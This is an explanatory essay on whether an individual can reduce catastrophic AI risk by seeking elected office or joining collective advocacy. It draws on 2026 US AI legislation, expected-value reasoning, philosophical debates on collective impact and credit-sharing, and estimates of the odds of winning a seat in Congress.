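# Can one person influence how AI turns out? Running for office, joining a collective effort, and choosing between them

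## What would it mean for one person to influence how AI turns out?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large harm. People could lose control of AI systems, someone could misuse a system to make a weapon or attack infrastructure, or a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives AI takeover, AI-enabled authoritarianism and a deadly engineered pandemic as examples. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, and nobody can measure the risk directly.

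In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that defined catastrophic risk in numbers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined it as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Harm on this scale is far less severe than a permanent loss of human control, and the definition leaves out the seizure of power by a few people. A law could therefore reduce catastrophic risk as the bill defines it while doing little to prevent either of those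 outcomes.

### Who takes the decisions

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their investors, customers and employees all have some influence over those choices.

Legislatures can pass laws that bind AI developers. Presidents and state governors can veto bills, and they can also act on their own. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Regulators write and enforce detailed rules, sometimes without a new law. When OpenAI set out to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated and, according to 80,000 Hours, imposed several legal controls and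 safeguards. Courts decide whether a rule is valid and which government had the authority to make it.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections of 3 November in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll shows that the subject has reached ordinary politics, but it is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because it doesn't distinguish voters who fear losing control of AI from those who are angry about a nearby data centre.

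### From a person to the level of risk

Most people hold none of these positions, and even those who do can't change the level of risk directly. A person has to work through a position or group to affect a decision, the decision has to change how developers behave, and that change has to alter the level of risk. Influence can be lost at each step.

Suppose Ana, a hospital pharmacist, wants outside auditors to test new AI models before release, and she runs for her state's senate to make that the law. She may lose the primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. If she wins the seat, her bill may die in committee, or the governor may veto it. If the governor signs it, developers may hire lenient auditors and release their models on the same dates as before, or they may have been about to hire good auditors anyway. If the audits lead developers to fix faults, a disaster may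 still come from a fault no auditor looked for, or from a company beyond the law's reach. If Ana had instead joined a campaign for the same bill, the early steps would be different, because the campaign might win without her or lose with her, but the later steps would be the same.

Something close to the middle of Ana's story happened in Utah in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former technology salesman, wrote HB 286, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary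 by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to reintroduce the legislation next session.

Bills can also stall in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the parts before the House Science Committee cleared it in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who chairs the House task force on AI, called the process "frustratingly slow".

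On the last links, from passing a law to reducing harm, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* offers a comparison from drug policy. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. One episode cannot show what AI laws will do, but the same problem could easily arise if lawmakers write rules for a current AI threat and the threat then changes.

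Some people are close enough to decisions about AI to influence them without going through a legislature. An engineer can do this by persuading her own company to delay a release, and a lawyer can do it by briefing an attorney general's office on an open investigation.

### Counterfactual influence, replacement and expected value

A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens if they act and what would happen if they didn't. If Ana wins her seat and passes her bill, but her opponent would have passed the same bill, she has no counterfactual influence on the law.

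How much influence a person gains from a seat or a job depends on what their replacement, the person who would otherwise hold it, would have done. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* applies this idea to Scott Wiener, a state senator from a safely Democratic district in California who wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the state's Democratic governor vetoed in 2024. The guide argues that a different Democrat in that seat would probably have put other issues first, or might even have opposed such a bill. It says much the same of Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI and whose safe seat would otherwise have gone to a more typical Republican. Both judgements are plausible, but nobody can check them because the replacements never held the seats. The guide also says that its readers have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace, though it concedes that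 people with other priorities might disagree.

Expected value brings the pieces together. It is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over all results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

In this example with invented numbers, Ana has a 1 in 10 chance of winning. If she wins, there is a 1 in 10 chance that an audit law passes which would otherwise have failed. If it passes, there is an even chance that it changes what developers do, and if it does, an even chance that the change makes AI safer. Multiplying these probabilities gives her a 1 in 400 chance of success. If success would lower the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1 in 1,000, Ana's expected reduction in risk is 1 in 400,000, or 2.5 in a million.

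The sum should also include bad results. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that her law makes matters worse by the same amount, say by persuading the public that the danger is under control, the total falls to 1.5 in a million. These inputs are guesses, and an error of a factor of ten in any one link changes the estimated benefit by the same factor, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a single confident figure. Still, writing the links down shows which of them the answer depends on.

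### Changing a law, changing the risk, and knowing it

People who argue over whether one person can make a difference often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that one person can change a law, that they can change the level of risk, and that they can know they have done so.

Assessing whether one person changed a law involves looking at drafts, votes and the recollections of those in the room, and judging what someone else in that person's position would have done. Showing that the person changed the level of risk also requires evidence that developers acted differently because of the law, and reasons to think this difference affects the chance of catastrophe, neither of which an account of how the bill passed provides.

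It is even harder to know whether one person made a difference. 80,000 Hours warns would-be advocates that several groups may work on an issue at once and all claim part of the credit. It also advises people entering government to expect real uncertainty about whether their work does good. That uncertainty can persist even with good statistics. Deaths rose after Congress passed the opioid laws, but they might have risen faster if it had done nothing. For an AI catastrophe, there isn't even a yearly count. If the catastrophe never happens, no one will be able to tell the precaution that prevented it from the many that were unnecessary.

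A person could therefore lower the risk and never find out. Not knowing is a reason to be modest about one's achievements, and perhaps to expect a frustrating career, but it does not show that the effort had no effect. A law can also carry a famous name without making anyone safer.

### The two routes

The office route means winning an election and using the powers of the post. The post can be a seat on a local council or in a state or national legislature, or it can be head of government (a president, a prime minister or, within a US state, a governor). Powers differ greatly between posts. For example, a state senator can write a bill and vote on it, while a governor can veto it alone.

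The collective route means joining others who want the same outcome. People can do this with little commitment by signing an open letter, calling their representative, giving money, or joining a protest or boycott. They can commit more by volunteering regularly or taking a paid job. 80,000 Hours describes professional work that includes meeting lawmakers and company staff, building coalitions, organising volunteers and explaining the issue to the public. Founding an organisation takes the most commitment. Working on someone else's election campaign also belongs here, because the worker joins a shared effort and does not gain an office from it.

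Unelected government jobs fall between running for office and joining a collective effort. Political appointees shape strategy, but they nearly always need ties to the president's party, and they leave when the administration changes. Civil servants stay on and carry out policy. In Congress, personal staff handle a member's whole range of business, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours argues that even fairly junior people in these jobs can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to people with expertise.

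A person can also take both routes. While in office, Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June 2026 against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

### AI policy in late 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and its binding rules on frontier developers come mainly from the states. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws. The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents and protect whistleblowers. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a version that, according to the privacy group EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements. In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic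 risks and to report serious incidents. Binding US federal rules apply more to chips than to models. In November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted computing power from data centres abroad.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments for the models themselves. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and risk reviews, which the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the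 year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches.

The sharpest dispute in Washington is over federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Trump then signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan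 introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, and would bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte has not yet signed on.

The midterms improved the prospects of a bill like hers. Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But Trump can still veto bills, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) concludes that almost any bill will need his support to become law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them.

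## Can one contribution matter when millions of people are involved?

Whether a bill survives a veto depends on how many legislators vote for it, and their votes depend partly on how many constituents call, march, donate and turn out. Each person in such a crowd can reason that the result will almost certainly be the same without them. A petition with 40,001 names has the same effect as one with 40,000, so adding the extra signature was pointless if its only purpose was to change the result.

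The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls this the problem of collective impact. Enough people acting together can prevent a harm, yet no single act seems to make a difference, so each person can ask why they should bother (Nefsky 2016, *The Problem of Collective Impact*). Philosophers usually discuss the problem through factory farming or carbon emissions. In a footnote to *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky extends it to activism, because it is hard to believe that a government will decide differently because of one ordinary person's signature or attendance at a protest.

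For example, any one of the 99 US senators who voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws could have stayed home without changing the result. If Fiefia hadn't signed the state lawmakers' letter against a freeze on those laws, it would have had 202 signatures instead of 203, and Congress would have received much the same message.

Nefsky's problem differs from the free-rider problem, in which people have an incentive to leave a shared effort to others. A free rider may accept that their help would do some good and still prefer not to give it, while the person in Nefsky's problem is willing to help but can't see what their help would achieve.

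### The reply from expected value

The standard answer is that one person's contribution almost certainly won't decide the result, but it could. The probability that it tips a collective result from failure to success is called the person's pivotal chance. Even if that chance is tiny, the contribution can have a large expected value if success matters to millions of people.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, worked this out for a US presidential election. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, took from other writers an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. He then supposed that one candidate would be better for Americans on average:

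Expected benefit of voting = (average benefit per American × number of Americans) ÷ 100,000,000 − cost of voting

There were about 200 million Americans, so a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election makes a vote's expected benefit to the country twice the average benefit per person. If the better candidate would leave the average American $50 better off, one vote is worth $100 to the country, and it is worth casting if it costs less than that. This calculation applies only to voters who count benefits to other people. A selfish voter would weigh a 1 in 100 million chance of $50 against the trip to the polling station.

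Parfit expected the objection that no sensible person pays attention to such small chances, and he replied with the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but an engineer would clearly be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million people. If there are many reactors, each with many components that have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. Small chances matter when the stakes are very high or when people run the same risk many times.

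*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) applies the same reasoning beyond elections. Shelly Kagan was defending consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong, and his main example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 chickens also has an expected effect of one chicken.

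Kagan adds that whether a buyer makes a difference depends on how many people buy in total, not on when each person buys. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by walking past. If 67 people buy, two crates are ordered whatever any single buyer does, even the fiftieth, whose purchase set off the second order. In politics, likewise, the last senator to announce support for a bill is no more pivotal than the first if both votes are necessary.

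### A worked example

Suppose a measure passes if at least 1,000 people back it. Ben is deciding whether to back it, and he thinks the number of other backers is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 figures from 500 to 1,499. If 998 or fewer others back the measure, it fails whatever he does, and if 1,000 or more do, it passes anyway. Ben decides the result only if exactly 999 others back it, so his chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,000. If the measure would be worth $5 million to the public, his support has an expected value of $5,000.

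Now suppose the organisers tell Ben they have between 40 and 60 other backers. That range doesn't include 999, so if they are right, his chance of tipping the result is zero. The same holds if they have between 4,900 and 5,100. The table adds cases in between, in which Ben's uncertainty follows a bell curve around his best guess, with a standard deviation of 50. This means he thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within 50 of his guess.

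| What Ben believes about the number of other backers | His pivotal chance |
|---|---|
| Any figure from 500 to 1,499, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 999, give or take 50 | 1 in 125 |
| About 900, give or take 50 | 1 in 890 |
| About 700, give or take 50 | 1 in 7 billion |
| Certainly between 40 and 60 | 0 |
| Certainly between 4,900 and 5,100 | 0 |

Ben should allow for the possibility that his information is wrong. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the organisers' count is worthless and his original spread of 500 to 1,499 was right, his chance of being pivotal is 1 in 100,000. His support is then worth $50 in expectation instead of $5,000, so he may have better uses for his afternoon.

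### What people know about everybody else

The lower rows of the table contain the main objection to Kagan. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that it is a mistake to infer a chance of 1 in *n* just because there is a threshold somewhere among *n* people. His example is a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. So there is a threshold, but the sales history shows that one more purchase has almost no chance of crossing it. On Kagan's reasoning, each purchase should lead on average to about one more shirt being printed, but the true figure is close to zero.

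Mark Budolfson thinks that real supply chains resemble Richard's business, because every stage has some waste, which absorbs small changes in demand. Similarly, he says, switching off the lights in one house has no measurable effect on how much electricity a power station generates. He argues that the chance of tipping a result depends somewhat on how many people are involved, but much more on how far the expected total is from the nearest tipping point.

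Budolfson refutes the general claim that one act's expected effect equals the average effect of all such acts. Kagan had already conceded part of this. He imagined a telephone call proving that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, and agreed that the sixty-seventh purchase would then be harmless. Kagan treated such knowledge as rare, but Budolfson showed that a rough estimate of the total is enough if it is reliable and the threshold is far away.

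Budolfson's argument depends on everyone else behaving in stable and predictable ways, so it doesn't show that the chance is always negligible. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that when a social movement is asking people to change what they do, someone considering joining for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same, and so can't be confident that the threshold won't be reached. Budolfson allows in a footnote that voters may lack the reliable information his argument needs.

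In some campaigns about AI, one more contribution could plausibly change the outcome, and in others it could not. One more email could not plausibly have changed a 99 to 1 vote, but it might matter when a state bill is one vote short in committee. A contribution might also matter to a young movement whose size next year nobody can predict. Hindsight is a poor guide to these choices. No single vote came close to deciding Fiefia's primary in Utah, but his supporters had to choose whether to act before the votes were counted.

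Many political results also have more than one threshold. A legislator may ignore ten calls, ask an aide to look into the subject after fifty, and change her vote after five hundred. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that when a large group has an effect, either many of the contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large changes, and the expected value is much the same in both cases. That seems right for calls and letters, as long as the count is near a level that would make the legislator respond.

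Sometimes one more person only makes a result happen sooner. If Ben helps pass a law this year that would have passed next year without him, his contribution is only the extra year of its effects. That year could matter a great deal if a developer releases a dangerous system during it, but otherwise very little.

### One vote in a presidential election

Elections are the best-studied case, because statisticians can estimate the pivotal chance from polls. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did this a week before the 2008 presidential election. Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, in which almost every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there, so one person's vote has to pass through two stages:

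P(decisive) = P(the winner needs your state) × P(your state is tied, given that the winner needs it)

On average, an American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million, ten times the figure Parfit had used. The United States had roughly 300 million people at the time, so by Parfit's method an average vote was worth five times the benefit that the better candidate would bring to the average American, and a vote in those four states thirty times. Voters in states that were safe for one party had a much smaller chance than the average.

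In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a short proof that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be very small in an open contest. The proof applies to single-stage elections and assumes only that the probabilities of different vote shares rise to one peak and then fall. In rough outline, suppose there are N voters and the underdog wins with probability p. About N/2 of the possible results are underdog wins, so their average probability is p ÷ (N/2), or 2p/N. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any of these results, because probabilities decrease with distance from the peak. The chance of a tie is therefore at least about 2p/N. If the peak lies on the underdog's side, the same reasoning applied to the favourite's wins gives a higher figure.

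In a state senate race with 200,000 voters and an underdog who has a 10 percent chance of winning, one vote has at least a 1 in a million chance of deciding the result. A volunteer who brings out 500 extra voters for one candidate has roughly 500 times that chance, or 1 in 2,000.

Some models of elections give far smaller numbers because, according to Budolfson, they assume that people have very reliable information that one candidate is ahead. That assumption is fair for some districts, where the underdog's chance in Ord's formula is also close to zero.

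Chappell has noticed that when he challenges friends who call voting pointless, they fall back on the claim that voters can't tell which outcome would be better. That doubt is separate from the worry about small chances, because it would apply equally to someone who knew that her vote was the deciding one.

### Can an act help without making a difference?

Nefsky's objections to the expected-value reply go deeper than Budolfson's. She first argues that in some cases the chance of making a difference is zero. Parfit described thousands of people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among an equal number of men suffering from thirst in a desert. The full cart would end their suffering, but one more pint gives each man only about a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel, so no particular pint seems to make a difference.

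Kagan denies that such cases are possible. In his version, a victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount too small to notice. If the victim is asked after every switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change at some switch, and that single switch has made a difference he can perceive. Nefsky maintains that there are still cases in which one act has no chance of making a difference. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters less in politics than in the desert example, because votes, seats and signatures on a ballot petition all have a threshold at which the result changes. Her objection has more force against vaguer aims, such as making the public a little more worried about AI.

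Nefsky's second objection is a dilemma, which she illustrates with two drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles nearly everywhere and occasionally drives her old car to the woods to go hiking. The two trips can produce the same emissions and give the drivers the same pleasure, in which case they have the same expected value. The theory must then condemn both or excuse both, but most people would want to condemn only Ms Lavish.

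The same difficulty arises for activists. If the expected value of attending one rally outweighs that of an evening at home, it does so as much for someone who has been to fifty rallies this year as for someone who has been to none. Nefsky concludes that people have an imperfect duty, which requires them to do their part enough of the time but not on every occasion. This is a good objection to using expected value as a complete account of what people owe. But someone choosing between two kinds of work wants to know what they are likely to achieve, and the calculation can still estimate that.

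Nefsky also proposes that an act can help to bring about a result even if it won't make the difference between success and failure. Many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 thought their vote would do something towards getting her elected, and Nefsky thinks they were right. She doubts that they pictured their vote changing the winner. She doesn't count every cause of a result as helping, because a contribution can be among the causes and still be entirely superfluous. Her account therefore has to distinguish contributions that make progress towards the result from those that don't.

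Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, rejects the view that people should join in out of solidarity, whatever the effect. If taking part means doing something useful for the shared project, this view assumes that the contribution is useful, which was the point in doubt. If it means expressing support, someone could do that by holding a sympathetic banner at the roadside, without contributing their pint of water.

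Other philosophers doubt her alternative. In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo argues that her account gives the wrong results in some cases, so that people may have no reason to help in any of them. The account also has a practical drawback for someone deciding how to spend the next ten years. Even if it shows that an act helps, it doesn't show how much, so they can't use it to compare a year of volunteering with a year of running for office.

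### Dividing the credit

Parfit showed that crediting each participant in a successful joint effort with an equal share of the result, though natural, can lead people to do the wrong thing.

In his first example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform, an equal division credits each with saving twenty people, which looks better than saving ten. But four were enough, so the ten die needlessly. In his second example, there are only four possible rescuers, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. An equal division credits him with saving 25 people if he stays with the miners, which looks worse than saving fifty, but if he leaves, all hundred miners die.

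Counterfactual influence gives the right answer in both cases. By that measure, each of the four necessary rescuers gets credit for all hundred lives. Parfit didn't think it was an objection that this seems to count the same lives four times, because each rescuer does save a hundred people, with the help of the others.

Suppose an AI law cannot pass without a legislator to write it, a coalition to build support and a governor to sign it. Without any one of them there would be no law, so each gets full counterfactual credit. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, instead divides the credit among them. It is calculated by imagining that the participants arrive one at a time, and averaging how much each adds on arrival over every possible order. Here, the last to arrive adds the full value of the law because the others can't pass it alone. Each participant comes last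 in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

The two measures also differ when some participants could stand in for others. If two legislators have both offered the same bill and either would have been enough, neither gets any counterfactual credit. The four participants can arrive in 24 different orders. A given legislator adds something only by arriving after the coalition and the governor but before the other legislator, which happens in 2 of the 24.

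| Case | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator, coalition and governor, all necessary | The whole law for each | 1/3 each |
| Either of two legislators, plus coalition and governor | None for either legislator; the whole law for the coalition and for the governor | 1/12 for each legislator; 5/12 for the coalition and for the governor |
| The 99 senators who voted to strip out the moratorium | None for any of them | 1/99 each |

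A person deciding what to do next should use an advance estimate of their counterfactual influence. In Parfit's mining cases, the Shapley value gives the same misleading figures as an equal division, 20 lives in the first case and 25 in the second. But Shapley shares of a law add up to exactly one law, which makes them better for dividing a prize, or for a funder comparing the past records of several groups without counting one success three times.

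A group deciding together whether to begin should compare its total costs with its total benefits instead of using either measure. Suppose the law is worth $3 million, and the legislator, the coalition and the governor would each have to spend $1.5 million. Once two of them have spent the money, the third is right to finish the job, because another $1.5 million secures a result worth $3 million. But the whole project costs $4.5 million, which is more than the law is worth, so they shouldn't have started it.

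A group can also get stuck when each member considers only their own effect and treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Suppose two organisations can each back a weak bill or a strong one. The best result comes if both back the strong bill, the second best if both back the weak one, and the worst if they split. If both are backing the weak bill, neither can improve matters by switching alone. In 1984 Parfit argued from such cases that people must consider what they could achieve together as well as the effects of their own acts. He later called this a mistake in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), because decisions always come down to individuals, who should each try to predict what the others will do. In practice the two positions lead to similar advice, because one organisation can telephone the other, and that call is an individual act with its own counterfactual effect.

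### Tiny chances of enormous results

Parfit's defence of small chances has an awkward consequence. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magical powers to benefit a vast number of people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his promise, he can name a number of people large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Most people are confident that they should keep the wallet, and some conclude that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values.

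Critics sometimes call work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging, and its defenders often reply that it can't be one because the probability of an AI catastrophe is not small. An argument that circulated in 2026 holds that the relevant probability is the chance that your own act averts the catastrophe, and that you can learn little about this from how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a fair coin will decide the fate of everyone who ever lives, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because you have no reason to think he can affect the coin.

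This is correct, and it applies to a good deal of writing about AI that goes straight from an alarming probability to a career recommendation. According to the same argument, the critics are wrong too, since an individual's chance of making a difference is small but not absurdly small. Its evidence is that the outcome is still undecided and that almost anyone is within about four personal connections of a president or the head of an AI company.

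The four steps show how influence could pass from one person to the next, but they don't show that it does. If each person in the chain has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the chance of completing all four steps is 1 in 100 million. Others who replied to the 2026 argument asked for an estimate, and asked how high it would have to be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seat belt. Another reply compares AI safety with cancer research, where meaningful advances arrive every year and scientists can see whether their work is succeeding. A further reply is that people must also subtract the small chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, as in Ana's sum.

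Ignoring any chance below a certain size makes more sense for a whole policy or movement than for one person's share in it. Some philosophers favour this strategy, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting and credits with solving many stubborn problems. It would solve the problem of the mugger, but in Parfit's reactor the risk from each component falls below the cut-off and the plant still explodes. A large campaign can have the same structure. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the result, and the rule lets each of them stay at home, they could lose a cause that they would probably have won together.

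Ana's invented numbers gave her a 1 in 400 chance of making AI safer through her law. If a thousand people had the same chance in different states, they could expect two or three successes between them. Her chance of averting a catastrophe was 1 in 400,000, which is still larger than the chance Parfit's engineer had to take seriously. She can also check parts of her estimate against evidence, such as how often first-time candidates win and how often governors veto bills, but nobody can check the mugger's promise that way. The last factor in her calculation, how much a law would lower the risk, has the least evidence behind it. If she could defend it only by pointing to the size of the disaster, she would be in much the same position as the man who hands over his wallet.

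### Do we live at an unusually influential time?

The philosopher William MacAskill has raised a different doubt. He argues that we should start out thinking it very unlikely that the present generation has an exceptional opportunity to shape the long-term future, though people who work on AI risk often believe it does. If humanity survives for around a million years, as a typical mammal species does, its history will span some 10,000 centuries. Somebody who knew nothing else about the 21st century would give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. Evidence can raise that figure, but reaching even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in any other. Arguments about AI are perhaps not that strong, especially since people in many past ages have also believed that they were living at a turning point.

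MacAskill's argument implies that if later generations will know more and have better opportunities, it may be wiser to save money, or to build up knowledge and institutions, than to spend everything on today's causes.

Ord and others have answered that the starting point should favour early centuries, because some events can happen only once. If humanity destroys itself, or if one group takes permanent control, later people will have little or no influence, so each century has its chance only if nothing decisive has happened before. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps show how much difference this makes. Under the rule, if an event has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1 in *n* + 2. Counting the roughly 100 centuries since farming began gives 1 in 102, and counting the 2,000 or more centuries of our species gives about 1 in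 2,000. Both figures are well above 1 in 10,000, and neither shrinks if the future turns out to be longer, but the estimate depends heavily on where one starts to count.

Others reply that the evidence is stronger than MacAskill allows. Economic growth of a few percent a year is very recent and can't last for thousands of years, because the economy would outgrow the galaxy's physical resources. That makes the last few centuries unusual whatever one thinks of AI. Anyone who expects this century to be the first and only time that machines catch up with human abilities also has a specific reason to single it out, though that reason is only as strong as the forecast.

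The doubt also depends on humanity having a long future. If a catastrophe is likely soon, there may not be thousands of later centuries to compare ours with. This doesn't show that anyone can prevent the catastrophe, but it does mean that people can't simply assume a long future when they argue that the present is unimportant.

Someone deciding whether to run for office or join a campaign doesn't need to believe that this is the *most* influential century. An ordinary century can contain decisions worth influencing, and Ana's calculation doesn't depend on the distant future. MacAskill's argument is most relevant to people with money, which they can invest for their successors. A 40-year-old pharmacist can't save ten years of her working life for later, although she could use them to train people who will be better placed than she is.

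## How likely is someone who tries to win office to succeed?

Ana's calculation used an invented 1 in 10 chance of winning her race. A real candidate can get a first estimate from the past success rate of a reference class, meaning a group of similar people. Someone applying for a job at Starbucks, for instance, could find out what share of applicants get an offer. Estimating the chances of a candidate for office is harder, because each candidate belongs to many groups with very different success rates.

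### The odds of reaching Congress

80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?*, from 2015, starts with the share of all US residents who were in Congress at any given time. With 535 voting seats and about 320 million people, that was 1 in 600,000. This figure is almost useless to a prospective candidate because nearly all residents never try to win a seat.

Former congressional staffers are a more informative group, since 102 of the 535 members had once been staffers themselves. The calculation for them has four steps:

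1. About 15,000 politically oriented staffers work in Congress at any time. If they stay for five years on average, there are about 100,000 current and former staffers aged 40 to 75, the main age range for members.
2. With 102 of those 100,000 people in Congress, about 1 in 1,000 is a member now.
3. The average member leaves after 12 years, so the seats change hands about three times during the 35 years in which a person could plausibly serve. That raises the chance of serving at some point to about 1 in 330.
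4. Many staffers don't want a seat. If 1 in 8 do, and nobody else ever wins one, the chance for those who do is about 1 in 40.

As a formula, this is:

Chance of ever serving = (members from the group ÷ people in the group aged 40 to 75) × (35 ÷ 12) ÷ (share of the group who want a seat)

80,000 Hours then applied the same method to Harvard Law School, which had 18 graduates in Congress and about 20,000 in the right age range. Around 1 in 375 of those graduates could expect to serve in Congress at some point. Contacts at the school guessed that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 students would seriously consider running, which raises the chance for those students to between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12. The results for Yale, Georgetown and the University of Texas were within a factor of two of Harvard's.

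### How much depends on the guesses

The number of members of Congress who used to be staffers comes from a congressional survey, but 80,000 Hours knew of no good data on the share of staffers who want a seat. It used 1 in 8, which it called an intuition that could be wrong. The average stay of five years is also an assumption, and changing either figure changes the estimate a lot.

| Assumptions about staffers | Chance of ever serving, for those who want a seat |
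|---|---|
| Five-year stays, 1 in 8 want a seat (as published) | 1 in 40 |
| Five-year stays, 1 in 3 want a seat | 1 in 110 |
| Five-year stays, 1 in 20 want a seat | 1 in 17 |
| Three-year stays, 1 in 8 want a seat | 1 in 70 |
| Ten-year stays, 1 in 8 want a seat | 1 in 20 |

The fewer people want the job, the better the odds look, because the same number of winners comes from a smaller pool. This matters most for the Harvard figure, where the guess about how many students want office improves the odds by a factor of 30 to 50. If 1 in 10 students hoped to run but didn't tell their friends, the chance would fall from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 38.

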